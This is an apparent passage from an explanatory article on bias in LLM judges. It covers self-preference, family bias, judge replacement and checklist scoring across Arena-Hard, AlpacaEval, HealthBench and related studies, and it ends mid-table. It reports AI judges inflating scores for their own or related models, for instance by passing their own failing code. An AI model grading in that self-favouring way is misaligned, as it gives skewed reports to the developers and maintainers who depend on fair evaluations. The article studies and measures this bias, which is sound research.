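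GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive most often when the models it compared were similar in strength. Counting near-even preferences as ties, they were non-transitive on 4% of instructions for three models of clearly different strength and on 8.4% for three similar models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, had non-transitive preferences on 21% to 23% of instructions, regardless of how much the models differed in strength. Reasoning before the verdict, as Arena-Hard-Auto's judge does, made GPT-4 Turbo less sensitive to the order of the answers but increased the number of instructions with non-transitive preferences among similar models from 68 to 153.

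Most of these contradictions disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over both answer orders and repeated calls, and they found no case where A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. But the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but its win rate was 72%. The difference is 0.19 in log-odds, nearly as large as the handicap in the Gemini example, so the choice of baseline can matter as much as a modest bias.

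The paper attributes the unstable rankings to non-transitive judging, but a perfectly consistent judge could also produce them. Suppose a benchmark has two prompts, and the models rank, from best to worst, D, A, C, B on the first and B, D, A, C on the second. With C as the baseline, A wins twice and B wins once, so A ranks higher. With D as the baseline, A loses twice and B still wins once, so B ranks higher. Models that are good at different tasks can swap places when the baseline changes, even if the judge makes no errors. Chance may also explain some of the changes among models with similar scores.

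Comparing every pair of models avoids dependence on a single opponent. With length control, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such a round-robin tournament raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, though with only 20 models, a gain this small could be chance. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since a model joining a leaderboard of 20 would have to face all of them. Xu and colleagues propose matching each new model with opponents of similar strength instead. This takes about five pairings and agrees with human rankings almost as well as the full round-robin.

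Adding opponents does not remove a family bonus, however. The judge applies the bonus in every comparison between a relative and an outsider, so a larger tournament makes the fitted strengths more precise but leaves those of the judge's relatives too high by h compared with everyone else's.

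## Rankings before and after a change of judge

Having a second judge grade the same answers is the most direct way to see how much a ranking depends on its judge. The prompts, candidates and baseline model stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the judge or from chance. Self-preference is only one possible cause, because judges also differ in how leniently they grade, which styles they rate highly and how many mistakes they detect.

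### Arena-Hard-Auto under different judges

Li and colleagues tried four judges in the Arena-Hard paper and compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's.

| Judge | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 70.5% |

The ranking by GPT-4-Turbo, the benchmark's usual judge, correlated slightly less with the human ranking than Gemini's did. The difference is about as large as the drop in correlation when a single model in a list of 20 moves from sixth place to first. The rankings by Claude and Llama were much further from the human one.

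Correlations do not show which models changed rank. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, OpenAI's models ranked higher than they did with human judges and Claude models ranked lower, in both cases by less than one place on average. Li and colleagues call these shifts small, and combining judges reduced them.

The benchmark's launch post has scores for individual models. Li and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus regrade nine models that GPT-4 Turbo had already graded against GPT-4-0314.

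| Model | Score from GPT-4 Turbo | Score from Claude 3 Opus | Change | Rank | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 78.0 | 76.3 | −1.7 | 1 → 1 | 619 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 71.8 | +11.4 | 2 → 2 | 541 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 63.6 | +16.8 | 3 → 3 | 552 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 56.1 | +14.6 | 4 → 4 | 505 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 37.9 | 30.6 | −7.3 | 5 → 9 | 354 |
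| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8 | 34.7 | +9.9 | 6 → 8 | 401 |
| Mixtral | 23.4 | 34.8 | +11.4 | 7 → 7 | 457 |
| Yi-34B | 23.1 | 46.6 | +23.5 | 8 → 5 | 611 |
| Starling-7B | 23.0 | 45.0 | +22.0 | 9 → 6 | 530 |

(The post labels the Mixtral row as the 8x22B model, but the score matches that of the smaller 8x7B model on the full leaderboard, so the length here is for the smaller one.)

The top four models kept their order, but the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.68. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4-0613 falling from fifth place to last and from Yi and Starling overtaking it. GPT-4 Turbo had scored the last four models within two points of each other, so their original order meant little.

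Chance is unlikely to explain the large changes. When GPT-4 Turbo graded the same GPT-3.5 answers three times, the score stayed between 22.8 and 23.1.

All three Claude models gained between 11 and 17 points when Claude was the judge, which Li and colleagues list as a potential self-bias. But Claude still ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Yi and Starling, which have no connection to Anthropic, gained the most.

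### Reading a table of judges by models

A model's score from its own judge depends on how good its answers are, how lenient the judge is with all models, and how much the judge favours that model in particular. Only the third is self-preference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges of whether answers were correct. Switching from one judge to another changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, although accuracy rarely changed.

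Several judges grading the same models make it possible to subtract the first two parts. For a judge A that also competes as model a,

Self-preference = [ s(A, a) − s(J, a) ] − [ s(A, k) − s(J, k) ]

Here s(A, a) is the score the judge gives its own answers, s(J, a) is the average score the other judges give those answers, and k stands for the other candidates, averaged together. The first bracket is how much higher the judge scores its own answers than the other judges do, and the second is the same difference for the other candidates' answers. Replacing a with the average of several related models gives the equivalent formula for family bias.

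In an invented example, two models grade each other and themselves out of 10.

| | Model A's answers | Model B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Judge B | 7.4 | 7.2 |

Judge A scores its own answers 1.2 points higher than judge B scores them. It also scores model B's answers 0.8 points higher than judge B does, so the self-preference is 0.4 points. Model A ranks first under both judges, so anyone looking only at ranks would miss the bias.

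The formula also gives 0.4 for judge B, because a two-by-two table contains only one such difference. That 0.4 could come entirely from judge A, entirely from judge B, or partly from each. A third judge from an unrelated family can help separate these cases. If it were neutral between the two models and scored them 7.9 and 7.5, a gap of 0.4, then judge A's gap of 0.6 would be 0.2 too wide and judge B's gap of 0.2 would be 0.2 too narrow. Each judge would therefore favour itself by 0.2.

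The formula gives very different results for the Arena-Hard table depending on the comparison group. The Claude models gained 14.3 points on average when Claude replaced GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

| Comparison group | Its average gain | Apparent bias towards Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Three OpenAI models | 0.3 | +14.0 |
| All six other models | 9.6 | +4.6 |
| Mixtral, Yi and Starling | 19.0 | −4.7 |

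The spread may be partly due to GPT-4 Turbo underrating outside models when it compares them with an OpenAI baseline. Switching the judge to Claude removes that disadvantage, with no corresponding change for OpenAI's models. Comparing Claude models with OpenAI models therefore combines both judges' biases toward their own model families. Comparing Claude models with the three open models is a better way to measure Claude's bias alone, and it suggests Claude had none.

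That conclusion would require GPT-4 Turbo to have a very large bias. In log-odds, the open models gained 0.86 more than the OpenAI models, over four times the handicap assumed in the Gemini example. Family bias also can't explain why Yi and Mixtral, which GPT-4 Turbo scored almost equally, were 12 points apart under Claude.

With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, Opus itself gained less than Sonnet and Haiku did, in both points and log-odds. If the judge was biased, it favoured the other two Claude models at least as much as itself.

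### Why a changed rank does not prove self-preference

Two judges will rank models differently when they value a feature differently and the models differ in it. Length is probably one such feature in this table. Yi and Starling wrote long answers and gained the most, while GPT-4-0613 wrote the shortest answers and lost the most. But GPT-4 Turbo also wrote long answers and gained nothing, so length can't be the whole explanation.

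Li and colleagues also tested how the two judges responded to length. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its score by 6.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and by 12.8 points when Claude was. Telling it to be chatty also made its answers longer but added less than one point under either judge. Claude may therefore have been rewarding detail more than length.

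The judges also differed in severity. Claude rarely rated one answer significantly better than the other, and it tended to treat the errors it found in code or mathematics as minor. GPT-4 Turbo penalised such errors heavily. Because Arena-Hard-Auto counts a significant loss more than a narrow one, a judge that avoids strong verdicts raises weak models' scores towards 50. This could explain part of the rise of Yi and Starling, but it can't lift a model above 50. Sonnet and Haiku rose above 50, and Opus, which was already above it, rose further. Their gains must have another source, which could be Claude's self-preference, its preference for detailed answers or the removal of GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards its own model family.

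On some prompts, the judges disagreed about what the user wanted. Given a coding question, Claude might choose the answer that taught the user most, while GPT-4 Turbo might choose the most practical one. Li and colleagues thought GPT-4 Turbo's choice was probably closer to the average user's, but considered both valid.

The two judges' verdicts were at most one level apart on the five-level scale in 80% of cases, but two judges picking levels at random would be that close 52% of the time.

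Two judges given the same written criteria may apply them differently. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier measurements of how well a judge's scores on individual criteria predict its overall verdict. These scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The paper attributes the rest to factors outside the criteria, although random variation in the verdicts would also lower these percentages.

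A fairer comparison would adjust for known differences in judges' preferences before looking for self-preference. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) systematically varies Arena-Hard's judge, swaps answer order in every condition, and includes a style adjustment based on the benchmark's own features. If Claude models still gained more than unrelated models after such an adjustment, length and formatting would no longer be plausible explanations, but a preference for the Claude models' tone or reasoning would still be possible.

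### AlpacaEval, where the order did not change

The best evidence that changing the judge may matter little comes from AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues had three judges grade the same five models.

| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0 | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
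| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges produced the same order. Claude ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Mistral Large ranked both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude above itself. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a preliminary exploration and conclude that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models.

The scores contain signs of self-preference. Claude gave itself 43.3%, slightly less than the 44.0% it received on average from the other two judges, but it scored the other three candidates 10.0 points lower than those judges did. By the formula above, its self-preference is 9.4 points, and Mistral Large's is 6.6. The third judge's own bias slightly inflates both estimates, and leaving out that judge's model lowers them to 8.9 and 5.1. GPT-4 Turbo's self-preference can't be calculated this way because, as the baseline, it always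 scores 50.

The ranking stayed the same because the models were far apart. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 15.1 points when Claude was the judge and by 2.0 points when Mistral was. A developer deciding whether Claude was worth a higher price would have drawn different conclusions from these two margins.

Whether the ranking changed also depended on which models were in it. Claude scored GPT-4-0613 lower than GPT-4 Turbo did as judge, by 9.7 points on AlpacaEval and 7.3 on Arena-Hard-Auto. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the drop helped four models overtake it. On AlpacaEval, the only model below it was a version of GPT-3.5, which trailed by 10.9 points under GPT-4 Turbo and still trailed by 3.8 under Claude. If the AlpacaEval list had included models such as Yi and Starling, its order might have changed as well.

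The AlpacaEval comparison also seems to use length-controlled win rates, since the scores from GPT-4 Turbo match the length-controlled leaderboard. The Arena-Hard scores had no length correction. The AlpacaEval rankings may therefore have been more stable partly because the correction removed a length preference that differed between the judges.

AlpacaEval's documentation on PyPI cites the unchanged order as a reason the maintainers correct for length but not for a judge's preference for similar models. It also argues that the bias mostly affects a single model on the leaderboard, because training on the judge's outputs does not seem to raise win rates as much. The later experiments on preference leakage undermine the second argument. The documentation does warn that judges tend to prefer models similar to themselves, and cites a big difference between the results of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on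 the leaderboards judged by Claude and by GPT-4.

### Changing the prompt or repeating the test

A ranking can also change when the judge stays the same but its prompt changes. AlpacaEval's PyPI page lists how well different judges reproduced a human ranking of nine models in the benchmark's first version. With essentially the same prompt, the correlation was 0.93 for Claude, 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.72 for ChatGPT. GPT-4's correlation ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across prompts from AlpacaEval and other projects, so changing its prompt could matter more than replacing it with Claude. These differences are uncertain, because in a list of nine, every swap of two neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.017. But anyone who changes the judge and the prompt together can't tell which change moved a model in the ranking.

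Judges also sometimes give different verdicts when they grade the same answer twice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed on repetition when the judge ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its output fairly random. The paper warns that on a benchmark of 100 questions, this could reverse the order of two neighbouring models that are up to 10 points apart.

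But changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. If a changed verdict is as likely to help a model as to hurt it, 13.6 changes in 100 verdicts typically move its score by about 3.7 points. With Arena-Hard-Auto's 1,000 verdicts, the same rate of change typically moves the score by about 1.2 points. Noise of this size can swap models with similar scores, but it can't produce the 10- to 20-point gains in the table of Claude's scores.

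Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise but does not always remove it. *Behind Aggregate Scores* cites one study in which GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts still varied slightly at that setting, and another in which open models run on the researchers' own machines did not vary.

Even small variation in grading can change the ranking when models are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, uses GPT-4o mini as its judge. It repeated the grading ten times on samples of 200 answers per task and found that the uncertainty was about as large as the usual gap between neighbouring models, so it recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

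Repeating a test with the same judge can't show how much another judge would change the scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this on 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, with three judges and five versions of the prompt. As the number of matches grew, the 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts less and less often, because they narrowed around one judge's scores. Intervals that also allowed for changes of judge and prompt contained the average at least 95% of the time.

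### Replacing a judge with a newer version

Benchmark maintainers usually have to replace their judge eventually, because developers withdraw old models. A newer version from the same family may seem the safest choice. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) offers some support for this. It compared five open judges and found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after correcting for how each judge used the scale.

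Replacing a judge with a related model is a poor test for family bias, because the new judge may share the old one's preferences. However, models with the same name do not always behave similarly, as the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 differed widely in self-preference.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether newer or larger judges are more accurate, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four datasets with reference verdicts. The only clear improvement between neighbouring models was from the 1.7B to the 4B version of Qwen3. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, and also rose on the Chatbot Arena dataset. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points between neighbouring MiniMax releases, and none of the differences was significant.

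A judge's accuracy can stay the same after a change of model while the ranking it produces changes. Two judges that are each right on 75% of pairs can disagree on up to half of all pairs if they make their mistakes on different pairs. The significance test in the study compares the number of pairs only the old judge got right with the number only the new judge got right. If the two numbers are equal, the test shows no difference, even if every change favours the same candidate. The study did not rank candidate models, so it does not show whether changing from one MiniMax release to the next would alter a leaderboard.

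Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied rankings of research proposals rather than models. They gave old and new versions of three open judges the same instructions and the same proposals, which were based on submissions to machine learning conferences.

| Change of judge | Rank correlation (τ) between old and new scores | Change in the top 30% | Pairs with tied scores |
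|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.613 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.506 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.175 | 59% | 86% |

The newer judges were not consistently stricter. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and Gemma's shift towards strictness was too small to be certain.

Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed when turning the assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the same version still distinguished good from bad in a test on code reviews.

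Some of the turnover in the top 30% is due to chance, because the judges scored each proposal only once and with some randomness. Some may also reflect better judging, since the new versions of Qwen and Gemma separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than the old versions did. A leaderboard would probably change less than these lists, because a model's score averages hundreds of verdicts, while a proposal's score here comes from one.

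Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change by writing a judge's score as

s(x) = g( w · z(x) + b )

z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of x on qualities such as soundness and novelty, and w for the weight it gives to each. b is its general leniency, and g converts the total into a score. If only b changes, every item moves up or down together and the order stays the same. If w changes, some pairs swap places. If g becomes flat, as it did for Mistral, nearly everything gets the same score.

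A formula can convert old scores to the new judge's scale when the two judges differ only in leniency. It can't correct for a change in how they order items, because two items with the same old score may need different new ones. In the study, converting the scores corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the disagreement about individual items. Maintainers who change a leaderboard's judge therefore need to regrade the old models' answers instead of adjusting their scores.

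Self-preference can enter through w if the new judge gives more weight to qualities that its own family's answers tend to have. This would raise some candidates and not others, which a change in b can't do. Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge before it takes over, using about 200 gradings of items of known quality. The check can detect a collapse like Mistral's or a change in order, but it wasn't designed to find family bias. Finding that bias would require test items that include answers from the judge's own family and from unrelated models, matched for quality.

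### Closely matched models

Most of these comparisons are from 2024 and cover five to twenty candidate models that varied widely in strength. Current frontier models are harder to separate. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* restricted its analysis to ten of them, differences between the models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four question sets.

On AlpacaEval, Claude 3 Opus's lead over Mistral Large changed by 13 points between judges, but Opus stayed ahead. A change a tenth as large could reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

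## Whether scoring against a checklist removes the bias

Benchmark designers can deal with a judge's preferences by replacing the judge or by asking it narrower questions. In checklist scoring, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion rather than on the whole answer, and a formula adds up the points. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a place to have dinner on a Tuesday with a vegan friend in New York. Many answers would do, but a good one names a restaurant that is in the city, is open on Tuesdays and has vegan options.

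Scoring against a checklist should leave a judge less room to favour its own answers. The judge doesn't compare its own answer with a rival's or choose a number on a scale, and tone and layout count only if a criterion mentions them. In ProfBench, which covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, only 3% of the criteria concern style. But *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that vague criteria can lead graders to fall back on their overall impression.

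The source of the checklist also matters. Wang and colleagues criticise DeepResearch-Bench RACE, a benchmark of research reports, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both its criteria and its reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored far above all other models, with over 97% of the maximum on each of four qualities.

### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations, each ending with a user's message that the candidate must answer. The physicians' criteria differ from one conversation to the next, and each is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good answer contains, and negative ones describe faults. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, OpenAI checked the verdicts of GPT-4.1, the only grader, against those of physicians. The score for an answer is

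score = points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a case from their test of their own company's medical assistant. A clinician asked about a haemophilia patient who kept bleeding into a joint despite clotting factor treatment and whose blood pressure was falling. The assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor but gave no dose and did not tell the clinician to call for help. The last column shows what would happen if the judge made two mistakes in the assistant's favour.

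| Criterion | Points | Correct verdict | With two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | Not met: 0 | Not met: 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Met: −10 | Not met: 0 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Met: +7 | Met: +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | Not met: 0 | Met: +8 |
| Total, out of 25 | | −3 | 15 |

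The correct score is −12%, which the procedure described by Ravichandran and colleagues raises to 0. With the two mistakes, the score is 60%. The first two criteria concern the same omission, so a single misreading could lead a judge to get both wrong and add 20 of the 25 points.

Such mistakes matter less in an average over thousands of conversations if they are rare or affect all candidates alike. But if a judge gave its own model 40 points too many in one conversation out of ten and made no such mistakes for other models, its model's average would rise by 4 points.

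Checklists can also reward length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional, a newer version with 525 cases from clinicians, adjusts its score for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models as both judges and candidates: GPT-5, GPT-oss-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models, and three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They began with objective criteria. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and they used each of its 5,685 software tests as a criterion.

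Their measure uses only the criteria that an answer fails:

R(J) = O(J, J) / mean of O(J, G) over models G from other families

O(J, G) is the share of G's failed criteria that judge J wrongly marks as met. A judge that is equally lenient with every model has a ratio of 1. The table shows six of the judges on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | Own failed tests marked as passed | Other families' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
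|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but its programs failed only 337 tests. Wrongly passing 128 of them would raise its pass rate by 2.3 points, while the same kind of mistake would raise the pass rate of the average model from another family by 0.4 points. GPT-5 already led the next model by about 4 points, so its rank would not change.

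Strong models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three other strong models on tests that both GPT-5's program and the other model's program failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as the other model's. This doesn't show that GPT-5 favoured its own work as such, because it had to predict the result by reading the code instead of running it, and may have repeated the mistake it made when writing the program.

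The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. Eleven ratios were above 1, but only those for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) were clearly so. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it rests on seven wrongly accepted criteria out of 32. Some judges could hardly detect failures. Gemma 3 4B, for example, accepted 99% of its own failures and 96% of those from other families.

Longer reasoning did not reduce the bias on IFEval. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but it also raised the model's ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. Wang and colleagues also found that more reasoning generally brought judges closer to human experts but made them treat different models less evenly.

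### Self-preference on HealthBench

HealthBench has no program to check whether an answer was, for example, clear enough for a layperson, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each family, as the gold judgment. For each judge, they took the difference between its score for a model and the panel's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference over all models to correct for the judge's general leniency.

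Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, the largest shift, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. Llama 4 Scout gained 2.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.5, and the rest gained less than a point or lost up to 2.1. Five of the twelve judges lowered their own scores, although the paper describes a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves.

With Gemma 3 4B as the judge, adding these shifts to the panel's scores would move that model from tenth place to fifth and GPT-5 from first to fourth. Few maintainers would pick such a weak judge, which matched the panel on only 71% of criteria. Its self-preference is also probably smaller than 10.9 points, because six other judges overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points. With GPT-5 as the judge, it would stay first, and its lead over the second model would grow from 8 to 14 points.

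The choice of panel affects these estimates. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five judges on the panel, so its verdicts were compared partly with themselves. Its ratio was 1.00 with the full panel and 1.26 when the researchers left it out, while GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67. None of the twelve judges was GPT-4.1, so the study does not show how large the bias is in published HealthBench scores.

The researchers fitted a regression to 211,872 verdicts to find out which criteria lead judges to favour their own answers. It estimates how much a property of a criterion raises the odds of an undeserved favourable verdict for the judge's own answers, beyond its effect on other answers.

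| Property of the criterion | Extra factor in the odds for the judge's own answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: communication suited to the user's expertise | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Negative points | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |
| Longer wording | 0.98 | 0.94 to 1.01 |

Negative criteria raised the bias only slightly. They may be harder to apply, because the judge has to mark them "met" when a response is bad. A criterion's length made no clear difference in this revised version of the study.

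The results for themes are less precise, as the interval for communication shows, and they don't establish that subjective criteria lead to more self-preference in general. HealthBench also sorts its criteria by the quality they assess, and those on completeness, communication quality and instruction following showed no more self-preference than those on accuracy. Emergencies may be a problem because their criteria often require judging degree, such as whether the advice to seek help came early and clearly enough.

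### The same answer, ranked by its own model and by others

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 620 questions that physicians had asked at work. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the answers overall from best to worst.

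The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, holds the answer fixed and changes only the judge. For the answer of model j to question q,

D_jq = [1 / (J − 1)] · Σ_{k ≠ j} r_kqj − r_jqj

J is the number of judges, here eight, and r_kqj is the rank judge k gives the answer. The first term is the answer's average rank from the seven other judges, and the second is its rank from the model that wrote it. A positive result means the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other judges did on average. The table's two columns of ranks are calculated from the study's overall average ranks and the share of rivals each judge placed below itself.

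| Model | Average rank from outside judges | Average rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

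All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them 1.22 places higher on average than outside judges did. For Claude Opus 5 the gap was 0.97 places. It could not have been much larger, because outside judges already ranked the model's answers second on average and the model nearly always ranked them first.

The measure slightly overstates the average bias. A judge that moves its own answer up one place pushes the other seven down by a seventh of a place on average, so biased outside judges rank a model's answer slightly too low. If all eight judges were equally biased, a true bias of 1.07 places would produce the measured 1.22.

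Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say this figure can't separate family bias from self-preference, because it includes each model's ranking of its own answer. But combining it with the figure of 1.22 gives a rough estimate of each. If a judge raises its own answer by *a* places and its sibling's by *b*, compared with judges from other families, then (*a* + *b*) / 2 = 1.27 and *a* − *b* / 7 = 1.22. This gives about 1.4 places for its own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's, so a benchmark that only stopped models from judging their own answers would leave much of the bias in place.

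The study also had the eight models act as physicians in 200 conversations with a simulated patient. Judges saw the first two, four, six or all eight turns. The average bias was 0.57, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.61 places respectively, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.17). The bias of individual judges changed more. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.77 to 1.20 between two and eight turns, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 1.05 to 0.65.

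Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so a model that disagreed with the outside judges may sometimes have been right. That could explain some of the gap for a single model, but it probably doesn't explain why all eight disagreed in their own favour.

### Checklists compared with overall verdicts

Pombal and colleagues made the most direct comparison by having the nine open models judge the same IFEval answers in several formats. Self-preference was significantly stronger when judges compared two answers than when they marked criteria. But marking criteria was no better than single-answer grading, and marking them one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than marking them all at once. Every format gave the judge the same list of criteria, so the experiment tests how the form of the verdict affects the bias, but not whether having criteria reduces it.

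Ansari and colleagues tested that benefit on 100 of their questions by removing the five scales from the prompt. The bias was 1.26 places without the scales, compared with 1.22 with them on the full set of questions. They conclude that designing the criteria is not an effective way to control self-preference. However, broad scales from 0 to 5 are very different from a yes-or-no checklist, and judges could ignore their own scores when ranking. The result suggests that listing criteria in the prompt does little to reduce the bias if the judge still gives an overall verdict.

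More specific marking schemes have done better. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open questions from Taiwanese entrance exams and grade both sets of answers, usually with access to the official answer. Luna gave its own answers 87.4% and Sonnet's 88.6%, while Sonnet gave Luna's answers 86.1% and its own 86.4%. Luna was more generous than Sonnet to both sets, by 1.3 points for its own answers and 2.2 points for Sonnet's, so there is no sign of self-preference.

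Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme for twelve of the questions. The judges agreed with each other as well as before when only the detailed criteria were removed. When Lin also removed the official answer, their agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.63 (1 is perfect) and scores rose by 7 points. Lin did not measure self-preference in these conditions, and a study of 24 questions with one model per family could easily miss a small bias. But a judge that can check an answer against a known solution has less need to rely on its own idea of what is correct.

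ProfBench compares judges with human experts, who marked each criterion for answers by OpenAI's o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues calculate how far a judge overrates each of the three models compared with the experts, then take the gap between the highest and lowest figures. They report that the benchmark can run with a gap of at most 1 point, using a setup designed to keep the gap small. The criteria also took a lot of work, as reviewers sent back 41% of them for improvement at some stage.

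Checklists therefore seem to reduce self-preference compared with pairwise verdicts, but there is little evidence that they reduce it compared with single scores. They are safest when a criterion names something the judge only has to find in the answer, such as a mention of fluid resuscitation. When the judge has to work out whether a program runs correctly or whether a warning is clear enough, it relies on the same understanding of the problem that produced its own answer.

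## Judge panels, exclusion rules and statistical corrections

Even if a benchmark keeps one overall verdict per answer, its maintainers can limit self-preference by adding judges, restricting which answers each judge grades, or correcting the scores afterwards.

### Averaging several judges

On Arena-Hard-Auto, Li and colleagues combined the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The combined ranking correlated 96.5% with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4-Turbo alone and 95.2% for Gemini alone. The 1.3-point gain over Gemini is small for a list of 20 models.

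The table shows how many places each model ranked above (+) or below (−) its position in the human ranking for hard prompts.

| Model | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Both judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4-0314 | +1 | +1 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 0 | −2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | +1 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | +1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −1 |
| Claude 2.0 | −2 | 0 |
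| Claude 2.1 | −1 | +3 |

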